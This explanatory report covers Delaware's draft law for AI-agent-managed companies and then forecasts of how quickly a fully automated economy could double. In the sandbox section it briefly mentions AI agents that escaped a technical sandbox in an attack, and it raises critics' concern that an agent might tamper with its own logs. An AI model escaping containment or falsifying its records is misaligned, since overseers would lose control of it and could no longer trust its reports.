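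Work on the draft law began with a legislative resolution in 2025. Delaware News, the state's press service, quoted Senator Stephanie Hansen as saying the resolution would put Delaware ahead of other states in testing AI agents in corporate governance. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) then reported that a subcommittee chaired by Patrick Callahan was preparing a framework, alongside a group formed by the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez. Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, names corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz as the main drafter.

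The resulting text, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. It creates the AIC and a "regulatory sandbox", a temporary supervised trial. For now, people could form an AIC only within the sandbox.

### How an AIC would work

The manager of an AIC must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The company's owner, called the member, chooses the agent. If the company has no agent, the member must run it and appoint a replacement within 30 days. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no agent for 30 days.

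Each AIC has exactly one member, who supplies the starting capital and must add more if the company falls below the required level. The member can be a person or a Delaware company, but only organisations can apply for the trial, so an individual would have to set up an ordinary company first. One AIC may not be the member of another. This rule would do little to prevent the robot companies owned by robot capitalists that Scott Alexander imagined, because the draft does not limit who may own an ordinary company that sits between two AICs.

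An AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether that could include a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough", but added that he did not believe a company would try it. Each AIC must file a reasonably detailed statement of its purpose and may act only within that purpose. The member can amend the statement, but during the trial the state can shut down an AIC that strays from its approved application.

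The agent must document every action it takes in a signed record. For the trial, "record" covers everything the agent receives as input or creates as output. The member must keep these records for at least two years after its trial ends and produce them when the state asks.

Many laws depend on what somebody knew or intended, so they are awkward to apply when software made the decision. The draft presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive, and that the agent intended any consequence an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. The law firm Fasken cautions in *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026) that it is uncertain how these presumptions would work in practice.

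### The trial and its gatekeepers

The trial would run for 30 months, and each company would have 24 months to finish its test, so only companies registered in the first six months could use the full 24 months. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

A committee with ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit. The Secretary of State would chair it and appoint two members, and the governor would appoint four. The other three would be the attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the state's AI commission. Six votes are enough to act, so the Secretary, her appointees and the governor's could make any decision without the other three members. The Secretary or someone she designates would also serve as administrator and have ten business days to review each application. The committee would normally have to decide within 30 days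 of filing.

Applicants can ask for exemptions from Delaware's laws, regulations and licensing requirements. They remain subject to its criminal and consumer protection laws, and any agency that enforces a rule can refuse to waive it. Callahan could not predict what companies would ask for. "We'll find out when people apply," he told Spotlight Delaware. The draft sets no limit on how large an AIC may grow or how many the committee may admit, although the committee can attach conditions to its approval.

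The administrator could suspend a company's participation or order its AIC dissolved immediately if there were reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken the rules or was about to. The company could appeal to the committee but could not go to court under the state's Administrative Procedures Act. This process would be much faster than a lawsuit and would shorten the part of the oversight lag spent deciding and giving orders, but the administrator would still have to find out that something was wrong.

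Before doing business, an AIC must tell the other party who its member is, that the member has protection from liability, that the state does not endorse the AIC, when the test ends and where to complain. The trial could be much narrower than its publicity suggests, because an AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an "entity", and the draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell to companies but not to shoppers, so a store like Andon Market could not take part. This may be a drafting mistake, since the required notice includes whom to contact about consumer protection.

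Records that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Officials could share them with other agencies, auditors and grand juries, and some might become public in enforcement cases. The committee may publish interim reports and must publish a final one within six months after the last test ends. Until then, a business deciding whether to trust an AIC would have no right to learn from the state whether earlier customers had complained.

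### Who pays when an AIC runs out of money

Suppose a Delaware company called Parent forms an AIC to run cold storage for food businesses. The AIC has $400,000 in cash and no debts. The Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $100,000. The agent switches off the wrong freezers and ruins $1 million of a customer's stock. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, orders the AIC to pay for all of it.

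The AIC pays first, which leaves the customer $600,000 short. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the AIC alone owes the debt, so the customer's lawyers would have to look for an exception to collect the rest from Parent.

The customer might argue that the AIC had too little capital when the freezers went off. Even a company that holds more than the minimum must have sufficient capital for its business, and $400,000 looks low for a firm storing $1 million of somebody else's food. If the court agreed, Parent would lose its protection against the claim that the AIC was merely its instrument or agent, but the customer would still have to prove that claim.

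Even if the AIC had plenty of capital, Parent would be liable if it had used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or had let it do business that Parent knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. Wilful violations here include those by someone who should have known that the conduct was illegal.

The customer's best argument may be that Parent, as the AIC's member, has a duty to top up its capital. An AIC's assets must exceed its debts plus the minimum capital. If the AIC has $400,000 and owes $1 million, it needs more than $1.1 million in assets, so Parent would have to add just over $700,000. The draft lets creditors enforce this duty. If the duty covers damages like these, the customer would be paid in full and the liability shield would protect Parent from very little. But under another clause, members are not liable for the company's debts "directly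 or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court would have to reconcile the two. Parent could also dissolve the AIC and argue that its duty to top up had ended.

| What the court decides | Who pays | Customer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| The shield holds and the top-up duty does not cover damages | The AIC | $400,000 |
| The top-up duty covers damages | The AIC, after Parent adds just over $700,000 | $1 million |
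| The AIC had too little capital and was Parent's instrument or agent | The AIC, then Parent | $1 million |
| Parent used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation, or allowed business outside its purpose | The AIC, then Parent | $1 million |

The last three rows assume that Parent has the money. When it applies, Parent must prove that it is adequately capitalised, but the continuing duty covers only the AIC's capital. If Parent is a small limited liability company (LLC), its own owners are normally protected from liability too. The draft makes insurance optional, and Fasken reports that critics ask whether Delaware should require insurance or a guarantee from the parent company.

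### Arguments for and against

Zeberkiewicz has said the liability shield is the incentive to join the trial. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worries about "outsourcing liability" and calls the AIC a "solution in search of a problem". Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state wants to define who is liable. Both comments appear in *‘Not putting brakes on’*, a report by the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY. The worked case partly supports both, because the draft does assign the debt to someone, but that may be a company with $400,000.

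The main argument for the AIC is that AI agents will do business even if they are banned. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, expect a ban to fail and the activity to move offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. They would rather give an agent a legal identity that somebody can sue. Nay founded Norm Ai, a company that encodes laws and regulations into AI systems and leads the partnership developing the plan with the state.

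However, joining the trial is voluntary, and someone who wanted to hide would be unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the attorney general. Callahan's example is also weaker than he suggests. He told a meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already lets AI agents use stock-trading platforms and that nobody is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong. But a customer harmed by one of those agents would know to sue Morgan Stanley.

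Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be "irresponsible to ignore" AI-run companies because so many businesses are formed there. Money is part of the reason, since company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has described a new type of company as a "huge benefit". At the draft's annual tax of $1,000, it would take 20,000 AICs to raise 1% of that $2 billion, so any real benefit would come after the trial, if the form became permanent, which she has said is the aim if the tests go well. Fasken warns that Delaware or another state could adopt such a law for the revenue, at a time when Texas and Nevada are competing for Delaware's companies. Critch imagined countries loosening their rules for similar reasons.

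Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, objects that Delaware has no overall plan for harm caused by AI-run companies. He hopes officials would keep hazardous businesses out of the trial, but says the proposal doesn't guarantee it. Hansen, who had welcomed the idea in 2025, told WHYY after the July attack by OpenAI's agents that such incidents gave her "a lot of pause". Callahan replied that those agents had escaped from a technical sandbox, a sealed computing environment, whereas Delaware's sandbox is a set of legal rules. The distinction is fair, but the trial's rules depend on evidence that the agent itself writes. Critics cited by Fasken ask how anyone could verify compliance if an agent might tamper with its own logs.

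Fasken also says the plan requires developers to build limits into the AI, and the AI to check each action against those limits. The June draft has no such clause, but it does require applicants to swear that they can switch the agent off.

### Congress and the wait for January

The plan's origins have also drawn criticism. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the official who would run the trial announced it with the founder of Norm Ai, the firm building it. The Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what agreements the two had.

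Representative James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October 2026 to request documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* quotes his concern that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also raised the risk of "regulatory capture", in which hidden interests use the rules to keep competitors out. He asked for records going back to January 2025, including officials' AI chat logs, by 9 November. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

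Comer will probably not be the one to pursue it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won the House in November, so their party will choose the committee's next chair in January. The Delaware legislature also returns that month. In late November the bill was still a draft and had not been introduced. It needs three-fifths of each chamber to pass because it imposes a tax.

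### What the law already allows

Nay argued in the journal *Science* in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. Quinn reports that several states also already recognise businesses governed through blockchain-based software, much like the DAOs in the fastest of Critch's stories. Delaware's draft differs in naming an AI agent as the manager.

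The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an ordinary LLC could be left without human members. Its founder would write an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, then resign as its only member. A court might refuse to accept this. An AIC could not continue that way, because the draft law would dissolve any AIC that has no member.

Most owners don't need such manoeuvres. They can form an ordinary LLC, name a person as manager and let software make the decisions, and they are normally not liable for the company's debts. The member of an AIC accepts more obligations than they do, including minimum capital, logs and a public filing that names the member. The state would also have a list of AICs and could order any of them to close, whereas no official has a list of the ordinary companies that software already runs.

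The AIC's weakness is that it has no human manager who could lose a job, a reputation or their freedom, and a fine on the company may not deter wrongdoing in the same way. An AIC's member could step in when the agent makes a mistake, as people did at Andon Market, but the draft does not require anyone to read the logs regularly. The state would depend on the member to report harmful events promptly, but the member would know that a report could lead the state to close the company.

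## How fast a fully automated industry could double

Delaware's draft sets no limit on how large an AI-managed company may grow, but the need to find people to build its premises, drive its lorries and run its machines would limit its growth. Forethought's and Binder's forecasts of a one-year doubling time assume that AI and robots can do all of this work, which no existing system can. The two forecasts use different calculations, and how reliable the figure is depends on the details.

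### Why labour holds growth back today

If a workshop has ten lathes and ten machinists and can't hire more machinists, ten more lathes would mostly stand idle. The owner therefore has little reason to invest her profits in lathes, and she spends them on something else. Binder thinks the American economy as a whole is in the same position. It consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment.

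Suppose that a robot can run a lathe and that machines can build the robot. A factory owner with ten lathes buys ten more, along with ten robots to run them, and her output doubles. The next year, she can afford twenty of each. Growth compounds because factories can now make workers as well as equipment.

Economies have escaped a bottleneck like this before. *Explosive Growth from Substitution* describes how land limited production until around 1800, when steam power let producers produce more without more land and growth accelerated. The economist Anton Korinek draws the same parallel between land and labour on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he says that about two-thirds of economic output goes to pay for labour. But *Explosive Growth from Substitution* also cautions that people use labour for far more purposes than they ever used farmland, and that labour's share of income has not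 fallen much so far in the 2020s, so labour could remain the bottleneck in some industries after machines have taken over others.

### A tenfold gain before the robots arrive

In a 2025 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin with human workers. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch what they did, advise them and coordinate large projects. Later, robots would replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, atomic-scale machines would take over production, because small things take less time to build than large ones.

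Forethought estimates that AI direction of human workers could multiply physical output by about ten. The figure combines three guesses:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, rounded down to 10

The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The last factor assumes that many people who lose office jobs to AI would move into manual work. In the discussion forum version of the note, Forethought expects the whole gain within a few years.

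This estimate looks too high. The best firms are partly the best because they hire the best workers, so the 2 and the 3 overlap. Existing machines would also limit the gain. Binder's growth rates, discussed below, imply that running every American plant every hour of the week would only about double the output of existing equipment. Good instructions may help a bricklayer work faster, but they don't speed up a furnace. A tenfold gain would therefore need many new machines or much better processes. It would also happen only once, so the economy would grow larger but would not keep doubling.

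### How long the first robot doubling might take

For the stage when robots replace workers, Forethought makes two estimates. One asks how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital:

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought gives both amounts in billions, but they must be trillions, since Binder puts the country's private plant and equipment at about $27 trillion. Forethought's summary table also swaps the numerator and denominator, but neither error affects the answer.

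Forethought then adjusts the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation ignores the cost of labour, which is roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. On the other hand, robots would be cheaper than people, and automated factories could run day and night. Forethought thinks these advantages slightly more than offset the drawbacks. Reducing the doubling time to a year or less depends on its guess that very capable AI managers could get two to four times as much out of the same equipment.

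The starting figure of two years is a little too long, because new factories would begin producing before then. If they reinvested everything as they went along, capital would grow by 2.6/5.4, or 48% a year, and double in about 1.4 years. With 8% of the equipment wearing out each year, it would take about 1.7 years. A more serious problem is that the calculation leaves out the capital needed for mines, power stations and railways, without which factories can't reproduce themselves.

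The other estimate is based on how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, if well directed, produce twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought gives two reasons why doubling the number of robots would take longer than that. First, the price of a robot today includes only a small payment towards the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the cost of the building over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the industry would need new factories so quickly that each would have to pay for itself in a year, which would multiply that part of the price by ten. Second, building factories faster costs more. Builders now need a year or two for a factory, but a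 five-month doubling would require them to finish one in weeks.

Both problems ease at a doubling time of about two years. In that time a robot would earn $480,000, or 4.8 times its price (Forethought says six times, which seems to be an arithmetic error), while the factory's part of the price would rise only fivefold. The robot would still make a profit because that part is only a fraction of the whole price. Forethought therefore estimates a doubling time of one to two years, then shortens it by up to half because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are included in today's price. The result is again about a year, but Forethought trusts this method less than the one based on factories.

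Forethought's note is not quite consistent about the initial doubling time, which it puts on the order of a year in the main text and at "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The appendix also points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years. But those industries were small and could buy steel, chips and labour from a much larger economy, whereas an industry that makes nearly everything would have to supply these inputs itself.

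### How much faster it could become

Robots should get easier to make as factories produce more of them. If they became twice as easy to make, the same equipment could turn out twice as many a year, and the growth rate would double. There are no reliable data on how quickly robots get easier to make, so Forethought uses figures from other industries.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
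|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest, which gives no raw data | 1 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |

At a starting rate of one doubling a year, the figure for the whole economy implies that the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Something would stop the process before then, so a forecast that relies on learning curves also needs an upper limit on speed.

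Forethought uses biology to estimate the limit on how fast a fully automated industry could double. Some bacteria can double in hours, but they may be too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their numbers double in days in ideal conditions, while rats take about six weeks. Forethought suggests that the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison favors fast doubling, because fruit flies in ideal conditions eat food that something else produced, whereas self-copying machines would have to mine and refine their own materials.

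Forethought also checks whether the Earth would fill up with robots before they could double that fast. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so the number could grow a billionfold. Extending the learning curves that far brings the doubling time down to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones and less than a second on aggressive ones. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, which casts some doubt on the other two estimates because the same method produced them.

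In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Philip Trammell points out that one of the most popular standard growth models puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so enough researchers working at once could produce arbitrarily fast progress. He thinks this can't be right, because having ever more engineers try to improve an assembly line at once doesn't speed up the improvement without limit. Forethought's later stages are open to the same objection because they depend on technology improving rapidly. Binder's main estimate avoids it by assuming no new technology beyond what is needed to automate labour.

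### Von Neumann growth with one product

Binder starts from input-output tables, the official accounts of what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate.

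It is easiest to see in an imaginary economy with a single product, say a general-purpose machine that can make more machines. Four numbers describe it, and the values here are only for illustration:

- a = 0.5, the share of output that production uses up as materials and energy
- k = 0.6, the dollars of equipment needed to produce $1 of output a year
- d = 0.08, the share of equipment that wears out each year
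- s, the share of the remaining output that goes into equipment instead of to consumers

The growth rate is then

growth = s(1 − a)/k − d

Suppose the economy produces $100 of machines in a year. It uses up $50 of them in production and puts the remaining $50 into equipment (s = 1). Each dollar of yearly output requires $0.60 of equipment, so the new equipment can support another 50/0.6, or $83, of yearly output. Wear on existing equipment reduces yearly output by $8, so growth is 75% a year. At that rate, compounded continuously, output doubles in ln 2/0.753, or about 0.9 years.

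| Share put into equipment (s) | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 0.9 years |
| 50% | 34% | 2.1 years |
| 20% | 9% | 8 years |

An economy that reinvested less than about 10% of its output would shrink, because it would not replace what wore out. The share in the last row is close to what America reinvests now. America's actual economy grows much more slowly than 9% because its new machines need workers, and the formula assumes they don't.

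### Binder's estimate with 402 industries

The full calculation replaces each of these numbers with a large table. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical series, has one table for the materials each industry uses up, another for the equipment it needs and a third for the equipment that wears out. If x is the list of every industry's output, the books balance when

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here Ax is what industries use up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment needed for every industry to grow at the rate g. Only one positive mix of industries lets them all grow at the same rate, and that rate is the fastest the economy can sustain.

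In his August 2026 essay, Binder counts 402 industries in the 2017 American tables, but the technical series uses only the 398 whose products the tables also track in matching categories. He then adds one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres.

In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% in the American economy today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. Robot manufacturing needs only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%, so the price of a robot matters less than it seems to. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in about six weeks, much sooner than Forethought's robot. But most of the economy's effort goes into buildings, metal and machine tools, which take much longer to pay for themselves.

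The table below converts his growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds another.

| Assumption added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost what Binder expects | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
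| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to finish | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. His headline estimate of a doubling roughly every year therefore assumes that the economy reinvests everything. If people consume some of the output, the same columns give doubling times of 1.2 to 2.2 years. In the essay, he estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The one-product formula gives a longer time at 50%, mainly because it assumes that consumers take their half before the economy replaces worn-out equipment.

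The bottom row depends on how much people would choose to save, and Binder uses a standard economists' formula for that:

growth = (g − ρ)/θ

In this formula, g is the fastest possible growth rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. His results correspond to ρ = 10% a year and θ = 1.5. If plants never stopped, g would be 0.95 and growth would be (0.95 − 0.10)/1.5, or 0.57 a year, which doubles output in 1.2 years. He thinks rivalry might push saving higher. If two countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one saved everything and the other only half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years.

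In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another replied that a planet full of automated factories could keep expanding without customers, and a third suggested an arms race as a motive. Most of the output on Binder's fastest path is machinery and buildings that factories buy from one another, so the growth doesn't require households to want more cars. But owners would have to prefer more factories to more consumption, and the tables can't show whether they would.

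Computing costs are a bigger worry than Binder's essay suggests. He assumes that a computer performing a thousand trillion operations a second can match a human brain, but notes that plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. In his technical series, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years when plants run day and night, though his essay says such a rise would not affect growth significantly. He told a reader that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but he expected them to fall quickly.

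### What the tables assume about prices and machines

The tables record dollars at 2017 prices. Prices would change greatly in an automated economy, but this affects the growth rate less than one might expect. If the price of steel doubled, the tables would show carmakers spending twice as much on steel for each car and steelmakers using half as much electricity for each dollar of steel. These changes cancel, so the growth rate stays the same.

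The cancellation fails when a category mixes unlike products. Advanced chips, for example, sit inside a broad electronics category, so a shortage of the machines that make them might not show up. When a reader raised this, Binder doubted that chips would hold growth back, but he admitted that he hadn't studied them in detail and that grouping them into a larger sector might hide the problem.

Prices matter much more to the robot payback estimates, because these value a robot's work at a human wage. Once millions of robots competed for the same jobs, their work would sell for far less, and each robot would take longer to pay for itself. Payback times of six weeks or five months apply to the first robots, whose work would still replace expensive human labor.

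The accounts can also misstate physical production. When Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, Ireland came out fastest, with a doubling time of 0.6 years, because multinational companies book profits there from work done elsewhere. He excluded Ireland, and also Britain, whose capital figures looked faulty. The other results ranged from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, with the United States at 1.3 on this coarser method. Germany has strong industry, so its slow result may partly reflect how its statisticians value capital. Binder couldn't find reliable figures for China, which he expects would grow somewhat faster.

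The estimates also assume that the next factory will be as productive as the average existing one. That would be a serious mistake in today's economy. If labour earns two-thirds of output, an extra dollar of equipment with no extra workers adds only about a third of what the average dollar produces. The assumption makes sense only if robots arrive along with the equipment and can do all the work. The estimates therefore depend heavily on full automation, and scaling them down in proportion would give the wrong growth rate for a country that automated most but not all of its factory jobs.

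New plants could be worse than average because the best sites are taken, or better because they use newer equipment. Binder allows for poorer ore in his mining costs. His measure of capital leaves out land, stocks of goods, and software and designs. Leaving out designs seems reasonable because a factory can copy them at almost no cost, but builders would still have to find land.

Assuming that techniques stay the same probably makes the growth estimate too low. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets producers drop the equipment and services that exist only for human workers, bring average plants up to the standard of the best, build cheaper and shorter-lived equipment, and use more labour where that saves capital. He also looks at American tables going back to 1947, and told a reader that they give faster growth too. Some of the old methods needed many workers for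 each machine. That is a disadvantage when workers are expensive, but it would suit an economy that could build its own workers.

Adjusting for wear would instead slow growth, because the official figures assume that a machine ages at the same speed however heavily it is used. Binder calculates that if wear rose with use, the growth rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points when plants ran day and night, and by about 9 points if they never stopped. Neither would lengthen the doubling time by more than a few weeks.

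### Physical output and GDP

Binder measures the economy's physical output and doesn't convert it into gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. He argues that the prices needed for the conversion would collapse once machines made everything. Most economists forecast GDP, so their figures can differ widely from his even for the same economy.

Suppose people spend half their money on goods that machines make and half on services that other people perform, such as childcare or live music. The quantity of goods doubles every year and the quantity of services stays the same. People regard one as a poor substitute for the other, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution below one. With an elasticity of 0.5, the combined output is

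2/(1/goods + 1/services)

| Year | Goods | Services | Combined output | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1.88 | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 1.94 | 3% |

Combined output can never reach 2, however many goods the machines make, because goods become so cheap that making more of them hardly adds to the total. GDP would behave roughly this way if households bought everything. But GDP also counts new factories as investment, so during a building boom it would capture more of the growth, depending on what the factories cost.

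Jones and Tonetti's low growth rates come from the same mechanism, the "weak links" described earlier. Growth in their model speeds up "remarkably" slowly, even though research is automated too. They still calculate that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, there would have been essentially no growth in private-sector productivity between then and 2023.

Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, found that in standard models AI can do anything from pushing growth below zero to raising it permanently. The results depend mainly on what each model assumes machines can replace. Binder objects that some low forecasts assume their conclusion. For example, a widely cited estimate by a Nobel laureate put AI's contribution to American GDP at about 1% over a decade, but according to Binder it essentially froze AI at its 2023 abilities.

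Binder disagrees most sharply with Jones and Tonetti about where the weak links are. If people are still needed only for childcare and concerts, factories can keep doubling while GDP growth slows. But if people still have to repair the machines that make chips, or inspect a building before anyone can use it, those tasks hold up the factories too. Binder thinks they would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it.

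For anyone trying to oversee such an economy, the number of factories matters more than GDP. In the example, combined output grows by 3% in the fifth year, which would look unremarkable in most countries, but the machines' output doubles that year.

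## How long the build-up would take and what could slow it

A one-year doubling time applies to an automated economy that already has the right mix of factories. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but too few machine tools and robots to copy itself nearly that fast.

### Robots, factories and data centres today

The world's factories had about 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. The total grew by 9% that year and has more than doubled in seven years, which fits Forethought's figure of six years for the latest doubling. China's total doubled faster, from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024 (China Daily, 2025). IFR forecasts that worldwide installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029,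 or about 7% a year, so the industry does not expect explosive growth.

Humanoid robots are much rarer. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) gives the IFR's first count, about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Many went to research institutions or to companies that use them to collect training data for AI models. Carmakers were among the first to try them, but each has fewer than a hundred in its plants. Bank of America's analysts estimate that makers will ship 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030.

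Few factories are close to running without staff. Western Europe, which is ahead of North America and Asia, had 267 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, or about one for every 37 people, according to IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* (2026). So far robots have taken over single jobs. Kommersant's *IFR* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes a robot at the battery maker CATL that fits connectors with more than 99% accuracy and has replaced manual work at that step. According to the same report, the robot maker Figure AI claims that its machines sorted parcels for about 200 hours without operators.

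The largest AI data centres draw close to a gigawatt each, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Binder estimates that a server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts and could replace some 130 office workers, if the software existed to do their jobs. On those rough assumptions, a one-gigawatt site could power about 83,000 such servers and replace about 11 million people. If matching a human brain took a hundred times more computing than he assumes, the same site would replace about 110,000.

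### Binder's path from today's economy

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder asks what would happen if full automation became possible tomorrow. He starts with a simplified model. Investors divert a fraction f of the economy's yearly output into a separate sector that machines run, and that sector reinvests everything it earns. Its capital grows at the von Neumann rate g. If it needs κ dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, it matches the size of the existing economy after

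t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/f)

The United States invests about 13% of its GDP in buildings and equipment. With g = 0.6 and κ = 3, diverting all of that investment to the sector would double output in 4.5 years. Diverting 1% of GDP would take 8.7 years, and 0.1% would take 12.5. Binder's figures are about five years for 13% and about twelve for 0.1%. Cutting the investment 130-fold would therefore delay the doubling by only about eight years, because the sector soon pays for most of its own growth.

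Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries and imagines a planner who picks the fastest route to the fastest-growing mix of them, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because America now makes little of either compared with what fast growth would require. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare capacity to redirect, and because power stations need a lot of capital. Since everything requires energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

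With full reinvestment and no construction delays, utilities output doubles in 4.3 years if plants keep their present hours and in 2.4 years if they run day and night. The table shows the effect of adding delays and consumption to the day-and-night case. Each cell gives the years until utilities output doubles, then the years until it quadruples.

| Share of output invested | No construction lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
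|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6, 4.5 | 4.3, 6.6 | 5.8, 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, 6.6 | 5.3, 8.5 | 6.7, more than 10 |

The middle of the top row matches the summary in Binder's essay, in which electricity doubles in about four years and again in another two. The number of robots rises from near zero to about 20 million by year four and hundreds of millions by year eight. For comparison, he cites an Epoch AI study of the supply chain for humanoid parts, which found that makers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million a year by 2030, but only if demand surged.

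In the first years, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Scrapping old buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most. America has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people are using most of it, and surplus houses would be little help in building a steelworks.

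### What "within a few years" means

Binder counts his years from the day AI can do all the work, and nobody knows when or whether that day will come. His path is the fastest one the planner can find, whereas real investors would take time to believe in the opportunity, and some would build the wrong things. Binder acknowledges that a slow start and longer early construction times would add to his figures. But an economy close to full automation would probably already be building more robots and chips than today's economy is, which would shorten the build-up.

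His results suggest that the first doubling of energy output would take four to seven years, though real construction may lag by more than a year. The 20 million robots at year four would be nearly 3,000 times the number of humanoids sold in 2025.

Electricity output grows faster over time in Binder's model, doubling after 4.3 years and quadrupling after 6.6. An official who judged the pace by the first doubling might expect quadrupling to take 8.6 years.

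The factors that could slow the build-up would affect oversight differently. A delay would give regulators time to prepare, but the economy would double just as quickly once growth began. A lower growth rate would reduce how much growth goes unseen, for as long as the rate stayed low. A limit on size would eventually stop growth, though perhaps long after oversight had failed.

### Clumsy robots and slow adoption

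The build-up would start later if robots couldn't handle objects well. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) notes that most uses of humanoids are still specialised and often require a person to operate the robot remotely.

Binder thinks existing machines are good enough for physical work and that only the ability to control them is missing. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder argues that an AI able to do every job that can be done remotely could also learn to control such machines.

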